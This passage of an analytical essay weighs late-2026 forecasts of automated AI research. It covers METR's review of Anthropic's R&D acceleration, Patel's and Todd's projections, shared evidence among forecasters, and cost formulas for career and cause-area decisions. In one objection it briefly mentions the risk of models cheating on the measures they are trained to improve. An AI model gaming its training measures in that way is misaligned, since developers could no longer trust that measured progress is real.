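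Outsiders cannot tell how well calibrated the updates have been, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that much of the missing material has several plausible interpretations, even for those who saw it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

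METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project and it wasn't confident. How much the pace has risen matters for planning. Someone who thought automated AI research was four years away at the old pace would now expect it in two years if the pace has doubled, and in just under three if it has risen 1.4 times. Further acceleration would bring both dates closer. A forecaster who had already assumed a doubling by late 2026 has no reason to change their forecast.

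### Patel's change of mind

Rodriguez cited Patel in her appeal as a former sceptic who now thought AI might match the best human researchers "within a couple of months". Patel wrote that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was "only a couple of years away", and possibly only a couple of months, so Rodriguez reported only the early end of his range. He expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

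His views still changed a lot, and he says it took about three months. AI's progress in mathematics influenced him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel grants Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking deep questions or founding new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. In his view, a system could make a lot of progress there by tirelessly trying thousands of combinations of known ideas.

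In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to readers, including one who used AI all day at work and saw nothing like the progress he had described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and said his own video editor's job was safe for now. But he claimed that narrow skill at AI research would soon lead to models with much broader skills.

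Cindy Wu raised a deeper objection, that most of the work in building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve on without cheating. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text, improvements that machine learning researchers can make without outside experts. Patel's reply is fair for early training, where success is easy to measure, but it applies much less to long, messy work, which was also the weak point in Todd's 2025 case.

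### Too late, too far, or all together

Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times. He wrote that anyone who now had to change their view a great deal had made a mistake earlier. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before the report.

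Forecasters outside the companies have a partial defence. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Still, outsiders knew that the companies had better models than they were selling, which was a reason to give wider ranges in their forecasts.

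Shortly afterwards, Mowshowitz also made the opposite charge, that people had then moved too far. The most alarming claims go beyond what METR concluded. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said that a "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. He projected that Claude would be leading that research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

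Two figures are consistent with many forecasts. A straight line through them reaches half of Anthropic's research in early 2027 and all of it a year later, while an S-shaped curve passes 90% by February 2027. Leading a task under supervision also requires less than deciding what to research. Still, Todd's version can be checked within a year, unlike a bare date for superintelligence.

The charge of copying has more substance than either side usually admits. Rodriguez cited Patel. Patel cited METR and Anthropic, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him write his essay. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data, and Mowshowitz quoted Todd and Cotra. Some of the money also comes from a single funder. Coefficient Giving, which funds 80,000 Hours, recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, and $68 million for Epoch AI, whose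 index Anthropic adapted.

A reader who counts forecasters instead of separate pieces of evidence can badly misjudge how far to update. Suppose the reader gives automated AI research by 2028 a 20% chance, and five forecasters then each announce evidence that should double the odds. If each has separate evidence, the odds should double five times, which raises the probability to 89%. If all five got their evidence from the same report, the odds should double only once, which raises the probability to 33%.

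Forecasters can share evidence without copying one another. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and its staff disagree with one another in public. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lacked a basic ability to learn, so his update went against the view he was known for. Mathematical proofs are also evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about timelines. The forecasters of late 2026 therefore had perhaps three partly separate reasons to shorten their timelines: progress in mathematics, models completing longer tasks, and faster research at Anthropic. That is rather less independent evidence than the number of forecasters suggests. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grants wrote in the autumn that people who took short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct". That is true of their views on the speed of progress, but nobody can yet say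 the same of their predicted dates.

### What each mistake costs a person

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't tell someone what to do until they know the price of being wrong. Let F be what a person loses by acting on short timelines when AI turns out to be far off, and M what they lose by planning for long timelines when AI comes soon. Acting on short timelines is better when their probability is above

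F/(F + M).

F is small for an experienced software tester who can take a year's leave to evaluate AI models, but it may be very large for a student who gives up a good education. The first-year student who compared doing research now with building a foundation used made-up figures that imply F = 48 and M = 5.

| Person | F | M | Act on short timelines above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tester with a year's leave | 1 | 10 | 9% |
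| Charity manager who must resign | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| First-year student, on the student's own figures | 48 | 5 | 91% |

The first two rows are illustrations too, but the spread between them is realistic. With 80,000 Hours' October probability of 40% for the next few years, the tester should switch, the student should stay at university, and the manager's decision is close. F is higher for someone with little savings than for the same person with a year's salary in the bank.

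By this measure, Todd's guide followed well from his forecast, because it gave students and established people different advice. For people who believed they might have only a year and could move quickly, Rodriguez's appeal followed from her forecast, but it followed less well for experienced people in other causes who accepted roughly the odds the organisation published. The job board's decision to drop senior global health jobs is the hardest to derive from such odds.

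80,000 Hours also responded more strongly to shorter timelines than to longer ones. When Metaculus and the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025, it told subscribers about the case for a longer path but kept its strategy. When opinion shifted toward shorter timelines in 2026, it narrowed its recommendations. Changing strategy is disruptive, which is a good reason not to follow every swing, but that applies in both directions.

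### What it costs a cause area

A cause area can split its people between work on early AI and work on late AI. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, the best share to put on early AI equals the probability that AI comes early, provided that both scenarios matter equally and work on one doesn't help with the other. If that probability is 25% but work on early AI has three times the leverage, the best share rises from 25% to 50%.

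If leverage is equal and the true probability is 25%, other ways of dividing effort waste the amounts below. Each amount is expressed as the cut in the field's workforce that would do the same harm.

| Share of people working on early AI | Equivalent loss of workforce |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | None |
| 40% | 5% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 90% | 70% |

A field loses little by overestimating the chance of early AI by 15 percentage points, but it does great damage if it devotes nearly everything to early AI and AI comes late. Under the rule, the reverse mistake is just as harmful, so a field that ignored a 25% chance of early AI would do very badly. If work for early AI stays useful later, as Greenblatt expects, overestimating the chance of early AI does less harm than the table shows.

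Other cause areas face a different pair of errors. If a malaria charity's experienced managers leave for AI and nothing dramatic happens by 2032, the charity has lost years of work and may need several more years to rebuild. If they stay and AI arrives in 2028, AI safety has gone without some useful staff, but the charity has at least prevented deaths in the meantime. Appealing to a whole community makes the error of leaving more likely, because people at the same few employers can't see who else is leaving.

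### Whether careers changed for the better

80,000 Hours says it has supported over 1,000 people in moving into work on risks from AI, but doesn't explain alongside the claim how it counted them. The support includes advice, "resources, and research", so the figure could cover both people an adviser coached for months and people who read a few articles before changing jobs. If all of them now worked full-time on AI safety, they would equal about half of the roughly 2,000 people BlueDot estimated were in the field about a year earlier. That is possible for the field's best-known adviser, but the 1,000 seems more likely to include part-time work, people who have since left, or jobs that BlueDot would not count.

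The number of shifts alone doesn't measure how much good they did. Suppose 30% of the 1,000 would have moved anyway, which leaves 700, and each employer would otherwise have hired someone 80% as good. The field has then gained the equivalent of 140 workers. If each move also deprived an old employer or cause of a tenth of what an AI safety worker contributes, the net gain falls to 70. Had the runners-up been 95% as good, the 1,000 shifts would have done slight net harm. If the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty, as Rodriguez's description of understaffed organisations suggests, the gain would be several times larger. The replaceability argument from 80,000 Hours' first years therefore applies to its AI advice too.

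A randomised comparison would narrow these guesses. If more people ask for advice than the advisers can see, 80,000 Hours could choose among equally promising applicants by lot. Two years later, it could ask all the applicants where they work and ask their employers how hard they would be to replace. 80,000 Hours promised in 2025 to watch for signs that its new strategy was going wrong. This comparison would provide a better sign than any forecast, because it would show whether the advice was helping people even if the date of AGI remained unknown. Todd's figures for mid-2027 would also be useful. If Claude were still leading only a third of Anthropic's research by then, the case for hurrying would be weaker, and people who had taken leave instead of resigning could act on that evidence.
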